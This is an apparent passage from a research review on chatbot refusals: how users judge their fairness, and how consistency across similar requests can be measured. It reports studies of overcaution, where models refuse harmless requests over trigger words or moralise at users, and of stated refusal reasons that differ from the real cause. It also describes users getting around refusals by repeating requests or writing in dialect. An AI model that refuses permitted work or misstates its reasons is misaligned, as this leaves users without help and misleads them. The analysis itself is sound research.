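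*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals by whether they cite the model's inability, the company's rules, the wrongness of the request, or no reason at all. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules or policy, and 1% cited inability. So the most common reason for refusing harmful requests was the one that Chatbot Arena voters liked least, and the reason that Nahar and colleagues tested was very rare.

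Refusals have also become less apologetic. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbot refusals tended to moralise despite their apologetic openings. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. They did not test how users react to the change, though they worry that moral criticism could shame people who are already distressed. Even when requests concerned suicide and self-harm, about 40% of refusals described them as wrong.

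### What a fair refusal would include

Research on human authorities suggests several ways to make a refusal fairer. Researchers have tested some of them on chatbot users much more thoroughly than others.

A chatbot could give users a voice by asking about their purpose before it decides. Tang and colleagues interviewed users who wanted this. One had mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he aged, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He would have preferred it to check whether it had understood him. A mental health professional made a similar point about a user who had asked where to buy methamphetamine, saying that a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from it.

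These are wishes, and none of the experiments above let users explain themselves before the decision. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test conversations, that measures whether a model that has refused starts to help once the user explains a harmless purpose. In work not about refusals, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. Neither paper measures whether people think a refusal is fairer when the model first asks them to explain.

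Voice also makes consistency harder. A chatbot cannot check most of what people say about their purposes, so a fluent or dishonest user may get an answer that an awkward, honest one does not. If the rule depends on purpose, the two cases differ because the chatbot has been told different things, even when both people want the same thing for the same reason.

Citing a rule might make a refusal look more neutral by suggesting that everyone is treated the same. It also attributes the refusal to the company's policy, whereas an ethical reason attributes it to a problem with the request. None of these experiments directly compared a refusal that cites a rule with one that criticises the request. The closest evidence is that technical refusals performed better on Chatbot Arena, but being unable to help is different from having a rule against it. Citing a rule could also put people off, since one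 of Tang and colleagues' interviewees complained that blunt refusals sounded "corporate".

Researchers have tested explanations the most. Experiments by Wester and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues suggest that people respond better to a refusal that comes with a reason, at least when refusals are infrequent. Results for other AI decisions are less encouraging. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) showed 929 people scenarios in which an AI system allocated resources, and varied how much the system revealed about its process. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness and trust, and the evidence was against any overall effect of transparency. Reasons may therefore improve how people feel about a particular refusal without doing much to improve their view of the system, which would match Nahar and colleagues'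 finding that reasons did not change overall ratings.

Researchers have also tested redirection, in which the system offers the user another route. Zheng and colleagues' participants found it about as satisfying as an explained refusal and clearly better than one without an explanation. Reactions also depend on what the system offers. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, which he had already thought of. Another was angry at first but later decided that the chatbot had been right to send him for help, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre.

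### When the stated reason is not the cause

Nahar and colleagues assigned the two reasons for refusal in rotation, so whether the system claimed to have found too little information or conflicting information had nothing to do with the question. The reasons did not tell users what had actually gone wrong, but they still raised satisfaction when there were only two refusals. High ratings are therefore no evidence that an explanation is true, and a company that chose its refusal messages by their ratings could end up with false ones.

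A chatbot's stated reason for refusing may differ from the actual cause in several ways. Language models generate text in order, so when a reply begins by declining, the explanation comes after the decision. Some models first work through a request in text that the user may not see, but the final reply may leave out the considerations that mattered in that text. Sometimes a different piece of software makes the decision. In Li and colleagues' tests, a safety filter blocked the response in 2% of cases, and a model asked about such a block afterwards might have no record of what triggered it. The researchers also note that models often say one thing and do another, for example by declaring a refusal and then supplying what the user asked for.

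*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests a related kind of self-knowledge. A model reads a request and predicts whether it would refuse. The experimenters then send the same request in a new conversation, where the model has no memory of its prediction, and compare the prediction with the response. The test covers 300 requests on sensitive topics and two paraphrases of each. A model that often predicted wrongly would be a doubtful source on why it refuses. But correct predictions would not show that the reasons it gives are correct, just as people can predict that they will lose their temper without knowing why.

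A better test is to change the feature the chatbot cites. Suppose it tells Omar it cannot help because the words "before it becomes dangerous" suggest a risk of self-harm. If he removes those words and it still refuses, they were not necessary for the refusal. If it answers other people who use the same words in otherwise similar questions, they were not sufficient either. Because a model's responses vary by chance, a researcher would have to repeat each version many times. Comparing similar cases therefore helps to check whether the chatbot's stated reason is the real one, as well as whether it treats those cases alike.

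If the stated reason is false, Omar may waste time rewording the wrong part of his question. He may also believe the system suspects him of planning to harm himself, when an unrelated word set off a filter. The refusal would then fail the standard of informational justice, even if it was polite.

Human reasons may often be unfaithful too. A judge may decide by intuition and only afterwards find the arguments. The written reasons still have value, because a higher court can examine them and later judges may have to follow them. A chatbot's reasons usually lack these advantages because they stay in one private conversation, and nothing commits the system to applying the same reason when Ruth asks her question.

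### How users notice inconsistency

Users can discover inconsistency by regenerating a response, rewording a request, or comparing their results with other people's. In *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025), one interviewee described getting conflicting responses after asking the same question in different ways, and five said inconsistent responses can erode trust. A student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) said he could trust the system more if its answers were more consistent. These interviewees were talking about information rather than refusals.

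People who get an answer the first time have little reason to ask again, so mostly those who were refused find out that the decision can change. If a chatbot refuses a request half the time at random and everyone who is refused tries once more, a quarter of all users will see it change its decision. If it refuses one time in ten, 9% will. Actual systems may be much more or less stable than these examples.

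Users who discover inconsistency by asking again also get their answer, so they may lose less trust than Omar does when he learns of it from Ruth. If they reworded the request and the second attempt succeeded, they may not recognize the inconsistency, because they may decide that their first wording was unclear.

### Trust after inconsistent answers

The experiments on visible inconsistency in AI responses concern answers to questions. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. The passages agreed in some sets and conflicted in others, where one named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and another named Germany.

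People who saw contradictory passages thought less of the AI's abilities, but they scored better on questions about what they had read after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct. They also relied less on the assistant. When people's first guess differed from the assistant's answer in a single passage or a set of consistent passages, 54 of 57 switched to its answer, whether or not it was right. When three passages conflicted, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. Several participants said the contradictions made them stop and think.

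Lower reliance is a good result when the answers are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports how often an assistant persuaded people who had disagreed with it, over four rounds with feedback. The rate rose from 80% to 95% for a helpful assistant, but fell from 77% to 54% for one of mixed quality and from 56% to 35% for an unhelpful one. People adjusted their trust in the right direction, although the unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time in a final test.

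Users may also lose trust in a system because its responses vary in length or layout, even when this doesn't make the system less useful. In *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, 31 graduate students worked on verbal reasoning problems with a chatbot whose responses varied in style. Those who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust, with a correlation of 0.62, but the damage was unrelated to their accuracy on the task.

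Inconsistent facts and inconsistent refusals give users reason to doubt different things. When two passages name different countries in answer to the same question, at least one is false, and the reader should be more careful with both. If a chatbot refuses to give a dose and then provides it on a second attempt, the dose may be correct, but the user has reason to doubt whether a refusal means that the information is dangerous. The user might then ignore a later refusal that was justified.

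None of these experiments varied strictness and consistency separately for refusals. Researchers could do so by showing each participant eight pairs of similar requests and a chatbot's response to each request. A lenient chatbot would refuse four of the 16 requests, and a strict one would refuse eight. The consistent version of each would refuse both requests in a pair or neither. The inconsistent version would refuse the same number of requests, but never both in a pair. Comparing ratings of the four chatbots would show how much each extra refusal reduces trust, and how much inconsistency reduces it when the number of refusals stays the same.

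## How can consistency across similar cases be measured?

That experiment, like any test of a working chatbot, would need pairs of requests that are alike. In a thorough test, researchers specify the rule, build sets of similar cases, have people check that they are alike, run each case several times, label the decisions, and work out how much of the variation comes from each source. Much of the mathematics comes from studies of human judgment. The results describe what a system does and are not evidence of how its users feel about it.

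### Fixing the rule

Researchers first write down the rule the chatbot should follow. For Omar's question, the rule might be to give any figure printed on a medicine packet unless the user mentions self-harm.

Gaps in a rule can look like inconsistency in the people applying it. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam under the official marking regulation. The examiners agreed fairly well on two of the three questions. On the other question, three answers reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, an omission the regulation does not cover. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Each examiner scored the three answers similarly, so each had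 a consistent policy. Training the examiners to be more careful would not have helped, because they needed a fuller rule.

Researchers also have to keep the model's instructions the same throughout. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models asked to judge whether texts were offensive tended to refuse more often when the instructions did not require an answer. Under those instructions, one Llama 2 model refused 74% of the time. Companies may update a model without notice, so *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends recording the version and the date of access.

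### Building sets of like cases

The safest way to create like cases is to repeat one request word for word. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, ran each request ten times and then ten more times with a different string of 64 random characters added to the instructions. The researchers avoided paraphrases because a small change in wording can alter the meaning, especially when the model is applying a written policy. But users often phrase the same question differently, as Ruth and Omar did, and a test without paraphrases doesn't measure how consistently a model handles those differences.

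A more controlled method uses matched pairs, which are inputs that differ only in a feature that should not affect the decision. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless requests that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing unimportant words, to check whether editing alone was responsible, changed refusals by at most 2 points. The paper treated phrases such as "without getting caught" separately. Deleting such a phrase often reduced refusals, but it also changed what the person was asking for, so the two versions were not a matched pair.

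If the feature is something about the user, such as their profession, researchers should express it in more than one way. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested requests that began with a claim of legal authority, such as being a lawyer. A Llama model refused 11 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer's claim and 12 with another, while Apertus refused 34 and 57. Both versions increased refusals in both models, but testing only one would have given a poor estimate of the size of the increase for Apertus.

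### Checking that the cases are alike

Paraphrases can differ in ways their writers did not notice. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models would back down from their answers, using five written versions of each kind of objection. One version led models to abandon their answers 0.9% of the time, and three others did so 25% to 30% of the time. Those three turned out to lack an explicit request to reconsider. The researchers kept the faulty versions because rewriting them after seeing the results would have allowed the test to be adjusted to suit its outcome.

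It is therefore better to check that paired cases are equivalent before running the test. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm this for paraphrases. For refusals, reviewers who haven't seen the model's decisions could read each pair and say whether the rule gives any reason to treat the two requests differently. Researchers could then report disputed pairs separately.

### Adding cases that should be decided differently

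Since a chatbot can be perfectly consistent by refusing everything, researchers add contrast sets, in which a small change to a request should change the decision. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes an older example from language tests. In "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that ignores the changed word will get one of the two sentences wrong. For Omar's question, the contrasting request could be the same sentence from someone who says they want to harm themselves.

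*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers took requests that a model had refused, all for usable harmful content, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model always answered for 263 of the 265 rewritten requests.

When requests are selected because a model refused them, the model may answer some of them on a retest even if nobody changes a word. If it refuses a request half the time, for example, it will answer it the other half. The researchers therefore used the original requests' refusal records to estimate how many of the 265 the model would always have answered if the rewriting had made no difference. They estimated about 29, so chance could not explain the result.

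Like pairs and contrasting pairs need separate scores. A chatbot that refuses everything scores 100% on like pairs, where it must treat both requests the same way, and 0% on contrasting pairs, where it must refuse the right request and answer the other. A chatbot that decides each request by tossing a coin scores about 50% on like pairs and about 25% on contrasting pairs.

### Running the cases and labelling the decisions

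Researchers run each input several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier responses cannot influence later ones. They then label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or a full answer. There are often tens of thousands of responses, so another language model usually does the labelling.

Measured consistency depends on the choice of labels. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of refusals over repeated runs, found that 24.9% of harmful requests received more than one label with three labels available. That share fell to 11.4% when partial compliance was counted as a refusal, and to 17.8% when it was counted as an answer. Researchers should decide in advance whether a move from refusal to partial compliance counts as a different decision.

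A single label may also cover different behaviours. In the study of objections, between 50% and 99% of the responses first labelled as abandoned answers were something else, depending on the model. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends, and this reply was first labelled as an abandoned answer.

Labelling errors can make a stable model look inconsistent. Larsen checked for this using requests that a model had answered with exactly the same text five times. The labelling model gave these identical responses mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests to one Qwen model, but for only 1 of 643 to a Llama model. Even rare errors add up over many runs. If a labelling model mislabels 2% of responses at random, a chatbot that refuses a request every time has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of appearing to change its decision at least once in 20 runs.

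Labelling errors that depend on style are worse because they can look like discrimination. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that informal wording changed a Llama model's verdicts about 12% of the time, but a GPT model's only about 2% of the time. If a chatbot replies more casually to casual users, a labelling model that is sensitive to informal wording may mislabel their conversations more often than other people's. Researchers can estimate such errors by hand-labelling a random sample from each group of users and by having the model label some responses twice.

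### Measures of agreement

Suppose researchers run an input n times and the chatbot refuses k times. The table shows how to describe the result, using 8 refusals in 10 runs as an example.

| Measure | Formula | 8 refusals in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | k/n | 0.80 |
| Agreement with the most common decision | max(k, n − k)/n | 0.80 |
| Pairwise agreement | [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)] | 0.64 |
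| Flip | 1 if 0 < k < n, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different runs, picked at random, gave the same decision. For two wordings with refusal rates p and q, the chance that a run of one matches a run of the other is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose decision changes at least once over a stated number of runs, so it is the average of the last row over all inputs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) instead defines it as the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. The input in the table would score 20% under that definition, although it counts as a full flip under the first.

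The flip rate also depends heavily on the number of runs. If a chatbot refuses an input with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one change in n runs is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot refuses an input 90% of the time, the probability that its decision flips at least once is 0.41 over 5 runs and 0.88 over 20. A company could roughly halve its published flip rate for such inputs by running each one 5 times instead of 20.

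Agreement with the most common decision has a milder version of the same problem. A coin toss scores 1.00 on one run, averages 0.75 over two runs and 0.69 over five, and approaches its true value of 0.50 only after many more. Pairwise agreement is better for comparing studies with different numbers of runs, because it averages 0.50 for a coin toss with any number of runs from two up.

All these measures are high for a chatbot that nearly always makes the same decision. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

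α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that researchers observe and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. When every input has the same number of runs and there are only two possible decisions, Dₒ is the share of pairs of runs on the same input that disagree. If the data contain R refusals and A answers, Dₑ = 2RA/[N(N − 1)], where N = R + A. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

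In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people sort ten items into two categories and agree on six of them. Alpha is only 0.095, because they put 14 of their 20 judgments in the same category and so would often have agreed by chance.

The adjustment can also make a fairly stable system look very inconsistent. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 requests twice each, refuses 96 of them both times, and refuses each of the other four only once. Its decisions match on 96% of the requests, but alpha is about −0.02 because the four times it complied are spread across requests no better than chance would predict. If the chatbot refuses everything, Dₑ is zero and alpha is undefined. Researchers should therefore report alpha together with the plain agreement and the refusal rate.

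For m matched pairs, the difference in refusal rate is

(1/m) × Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the refusal rates of the two versions in pair i. If one version in each pair has spelling mistakes, a result of 0.10 means the chatbot refuses misspelled requests ten percentage points more often.

A feature can affect decisions even when the average difference is zero, because increases in some pairs may cancel out decreases in others. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this problem but counts random variation as an effect. Two identical requests, each with a 50% chance of refusal, will receive different decisions half the time if each is run once. The difference between versions is therefore meaningful only when compared with the difference between reruns of the same version.

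### A worked example

Suppose the rule allows the chatbot to give the figure on the packet, and reviewers agree that the four questions below all ask for that figure. Researchers send each question ten times. The numbers are invented.

| Wording | Refusals in 10 runs | Agreement with the most common decision | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in a day before it becomes dangerous? | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
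| B. How much paracetamol is too much for a healthy adult in one day? | 8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| C. What is the most paracetamol a healthy adult should take in a day? | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| D. What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult? | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The refusal rate is 50%. The chatbot looks fairly stable when questions are repeated. On average, 90% of runs agree with the most common decision for each wording, and two runs of the same wording match 82% of the time.

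Responses to different wordings match 39% of the time on average across all six pairs, which is less than the 50% a coin toss would give. Wordings A and B match 80% of the time, but A and D never match, because Omar, who asked A, never gets an answer and Ruth, who asked D, always does.

The variance of the decisions shows where the inconsistency comes from. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for yes-or-no decisions with a refusal rate of p it equals p(1 − p), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It divides exactly into two parts:

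- **Variation between wordings:** the refusal rates are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and their variance around 0.5 is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25)/4 = 0.17.
- **Variation between reruns:** p(1 − p) is 0 for A and D and 0.16 for B and C, which averages 0.08.

Wording therefore accounts for 68% of the variance, and a test that only repeated each question in the same words would miss it. About 0.01 of the 0.17 is probably due to chance, since ten runs give only an estimate of how often the chatbot refuses each wording.

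Krippendorff's alpha can hide the problem too. If researchers treat the four wordings as separate cases and the runs as raters, alpha is as high as 0.65 because the calculation treats differences between wordings as real differences between cases that the chatbot has recognised.

Real systems can depend on wording about this much. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports that models asked to recommend local services never refused when the request used one particular wording that asked for a list. When the question was about advice or trust, they refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Whether these requests are alike is debatable, since asking for a list of doctors is not quite the same as asking which doctor to trust.

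Kishore uses simulated data to show how much agreement across repeated runs can overstate a score's reliability. In the simulation, three models score 120 texts by learners of English, using four versions of the same scoring instructions and five runs of each combination. For any one model and set of instructions, alpha across runs was between 0.91 and 0.94. But a coefficient that also counts the choice of model and instructions as sources of error gave a single score a reliability of only 0.74. Averaging five runs raised this to 0.78, while averaging four runs spread over two models and two sets of instructions raised it to 0.88.

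The same reasoning shows how to spend a limited number of runs on the paracetamol question. With w wordings and r runs of each, the expected squared error in the estimated refusal rate is

(variance between wordings)/w + (variance between reruns)/(w × r)

If the four wordings are representative of how people ask, an estimate from 40 runs of a single wording would typically be off by 0.41, which makes it nearly useless. Ten runs of each of four wordings would reduce the error to 0.21, and two runs of each of 20 wordings to 0.10. Running 40 wordings once each would be slightly more precise, but the researchers could not then separate the effect of wording from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on tests that a language model scores, uses three runs for this reason.

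### Noise audits

Organisations have a similar problem with their staff. *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues about inconsistent decisions in business, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm. The offices followed the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

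In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical. They recommend a noise audit, in which many of an organisation's decision-makers independently judge the same cases. In a summary of the book, also titled *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In an insurance company, noise was five times as high as executives had expected.

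The audit produces a table with a row for each judge and a column for each case, and the noise in it takes several forms. Level noise is variation in how severe judges are on average, and it equals the standard deviation of the row averages. Pattern noise remains after allowing for those averages. A judge who is strict in general may be lenient towards young offenders, while a colleague is the reverse. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's decisions about the same case, depending for example on mood or the time of day. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer doctors, gives the relationship between them as

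system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

with occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

A measure of inconsistency must exclude differences between cases that ought to exist. Kejriwal and colleagues imagine that everyone agrees 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and the other 40 are not. One formula for pattern noise, the standard deviation of the sentences' average labels, gives 0.49 even though nobody disagrees. That figure reflects only the mix of plausible and implausible sentences.

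An audit could compare AI chatbots that follow the same rule. Suppose one refuses 80% of questions about medicine doses and 20% of questions about picking locks, and another does the opposite. With equal numbers of each kind of question, both refuse half overall, so they are equally strict and there is no level noise. But for either kind of question, the variance of the decisions is 0.25. The steady difference between the chatbots accounts for 0.09 of this, and variation across reruns accounts for the other 0.16, which is the occasion noise.

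Sibony and Sunstein called algorithms "noise-free" because the same input should always produce the same output. This is true of a fixed formula for setting insurance premiums, but not of language models that generate text partly at random, as Larsen's and Yagubyan's repeated runs confirm. A standard audit gives every judge the same file, so it would also miss the effect of wording. To audit a chatbot, researchers have to add reworded copies of each file.

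### Individual fairness

All these measures require researchers to sort cases into like and unlike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition that allows for degrees of likeness:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the set of probabilities of each decision the system could make about x. The function d measures how different the two people are for the purposes of the task, and D measures how different their probabilities are. Under the condition, the difference between their probabilities can be no larger than the difference between the people. Computer scientists call this individual fairness, in contrast to fairness between groups.

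When a system can only refuse or answer, a standard choice for D is the difference between the two refusal probabilities. If two requests differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their refusal rates may differ by at most ten percentage points. If the requests have no relevant difference, the rates must be equal. Wordings A and D, with refusal rates of 100% and 0%, would satisfy the condition only if they differed by 1, the maximum on the scale.

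Individual fairness compares the probabilities of decisions rather than the decisions themselves, so it does not guarantee consistency. Dwork and colleagues point out that a system can always satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same probabilities. A chatbot that refused every request with probability one half would therefore be individually fair, even though Ruth and Omar would get different decisions half the time. In the worked example, the condition would rule out the variation between wordings but permit any amount of variation between reruns.

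The condition also rules out sharp cut-offs. Suppose a chatbot rates the danger of each request from 0 to 100 and refuses everything above 50. Requests rated 50 and 51 are almost alike, but it always answers the first and refuses the second. To satisfy the condition, it would have to raise the probability of refusal gradually with the rating, and so decide borderline requests partly by chance. Many people would probably consider that worse than a cut-off, since randomising was the least popular option in Meyer and colleagues' survey.

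### Who decides that two cases are alike?

Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the measure of difference is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They suggest the measure should be public and open to revision, and that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. A company that chose its own measure could make almost any pattern of decisions look fair.

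The measure must also suit the purpose. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who differ in most respects but may have a similar risk of stroke. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to let a human arbiter judge which people are similar. An identifiable person would then make the decision, but another arbiter might judge differently, so researchers would also need to measure the arbiters' consistency.

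The choice of which cases count as alike can greatly change the result. Suppose the company rejects the reviewers' view of the four paracetamol questions and argues that A and B suggest an interest in overdosing, while C and D do not. A is then comparable only with B, and C only with D. Of the 0.17 variance between wordings, 0.16 now reflects a difference that the company considers relevant, and only 0.01 is inconsistency. Agreement between like wordings rises from 0.39 to 0.80, although the 40 responses have not changed. If the company makes this argument only after seeing the results, Omar has good reason to doubt it. If it had published the distinction beforehand, he would be disagreeing with the rule itself.

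## How consistently do language models decide similar cases?

Current language models usually make the same decision when someone repeats a request word for word. They change it more often when the case is borderline, when the wording or stated purpose differs, or when someone argues with them. The evidence doesn't cover how users react to these decisions.

### Repeating the same request

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard safety tests to four fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word.

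With three labels, the flip rate over the 20 runs ranged from 18% for Google's Gemma 3 to 28% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Most requests that flipped did so only occasionally. On average, 94% to 97% of a model's runs agreed with its most common decision, and agreement fell below 80% for only 7% to 12% of requests.

Stability varied greatly with the subject. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that agreement with the most common decision averaged 0.57 for copyright, 0.82 for misinformation, 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for self-harm. The copyright group had 112 requests, but the self-harm group had only 15, all of them harmful. We therefore can't tell whether a model would be as stable on a harmless question that sounds like it is about self-harm, as Omar's did.

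Some of the measured instability may come from the labels. Two language models labelled the responses of two of the tested models and agreed on 89% of them, with a Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, of 0.62. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both labels matched, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Labelling errors may not explain the whole drop, because a response that is hard to label may come from a model that was close to deciding either way.

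Users can exploit this instability by repeating a request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied in full at least once. For half of those, a user would need no more than two attempts on average to get full compliance.

Larger models may be more stable. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four frontier models for misleading replies to 80 claims, such as replies that attacked the person who made the claim or changed the subject. Each request was worded 15 ways, and each model received all 1,200 combinations five times at temperature 1. GPT-5.5 switched between refusing and not refusing on 7.5% of the combinations. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 1.6% and Grok 4.3 on 0.2%, but those two almost never refused, so they had little opportunity to be inconsistent.

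Claude Opus 4.7 refused 39.6% of the combinations all five times, and refused in 47.3% of runs overall. The difference must come from combinations that it refused between one and four times, so its decision changed on at least 9.6% of all combinations.

Over five runs at the same temperature, the smaller models in Larsen's study changed their decisions on 13% to 24% of requests. The comparison is rough because Larsen used different requests and counted partial compliance as a separate decision.

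Newer models can also respond inconsistently at temperature zero. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to give a numerical score to a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, and gave a score in the rest.

### Changing the wording or the stated purpose

In Kanke's experiment, the framing of a request affected refusals far more than the claim it concerned. Averaged over all models and framings, refusal rates for the 80 claims ranged only from 19% to 30%. But GPT-5.5 refused every request that named a misleading tactic and came from someone who said they were running a political campaign, and none that cast the model as a debate coach preparing examples for students.

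This difference may be justified, since the stated purpose would be relevant under a rule that allowed misleading arguments as teaching material but forbade them in a campaign. The responses also differed, because the models nearly always named the fallacy when writing it for students.

Other differences are harder to defend because they don't follow any obvious rule. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 78% of requests for whataboutism (answering a claim by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing) when the user mentioned a political campaign, but only 9% when the user openly stated an intention to manipulate people. When the openly manipulative user asked it to change the subject instead, it refused 90% of the time.

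Decisions can also depend on instructions that users never see. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about protein design. It also tried four alternative system prompts, the background instructions a developer gives a model, on five of the models and 36 of the requests. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. Those of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points, so two apps built on the same model could treat the same question very differently.

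On the full set of requests, refusal rates ranged from under 1% for some models to about 95% for another. Each company may be applying its own rules consistently, with some companies' rules stricter than others. A refusal may still look arbitrary to a scientist whose colleague gets an answer from a different chatbot.

### Who is asking, and who is mentioned

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the group that a request was about. They took 800 templates for demeaning content, such as an essay on why members of some group should not have important jobs in technology firms, and filled in each one with each of 41 groups defined by nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

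Every model refused requests about some groups more often than requests about others. Among religious groups, the models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were consistently among those with the lowest. The models generally refused to demean transgender people more often than men or women, although GPT-4o's differences by gender were not statistically significant.

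Khorramrouz and Levy also used 400 of the templates to test combinations of groups. Requests about transgender members of a nationality or religion often received significantly more refusals than requests about that nationality or religion alone.

All these requests were harmful, so the model should have refused them whatever the group. The inconsistency hurts the Taoists or French people whom the model agreed to demean, and they take no part in the conversation. A rule that simply forbids demeaning people for their religion gives no reason to protect Jews more than Taoists, though a company could argue that hatred of some groups leads to more violence and calls for stricter protection.

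In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) varied what the prompts revealed about the user. They asked two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to write one-sentence responses to 2,219 text fragments from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user first said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English or standard American English.

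Qwen never refused. Gemma's estimated chance of refusing was 7.5 percentage points higher for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was white, and 1.8 points lower for one who said he was Singaporean. Haq and Saldías also report that dialect nearly eliminated refusals, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak".

Of the 1,743 responses classed as refusals, only 38 openly declined. The others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a fairly natural reply to an unfinished sentence. Gemma gave 630 evasions to the user who said he was Black, 116 to the user who wrote in African American Vernacular English, and 95 to the user who wrote standard English without a biography. Leaving out the biography, rather than dialect, therefore seems to explain most of the drop. Singapore English may have had an effect of its own, since it drew only 16 evasions.

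The difference between the stated races is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because those requests were identical except for one word. An evasion burdens the user less than a refusal, but he still has to ask again, and in this test the man who said he was Black had to ask again most often.

### Verdicts by models used as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, to decide which of two answers is better or whether a text breaks a rule. These verdicts are more like rulings than refusals are, because the model chooses between two sides or applies a standard to someone else's words.

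In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 questions three times, using the same answers, instructions and model version each time and a temperature of zero. One model's total score was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in the three runs. Yet the verdict (win, loss or tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of the questions between any two runs. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out.

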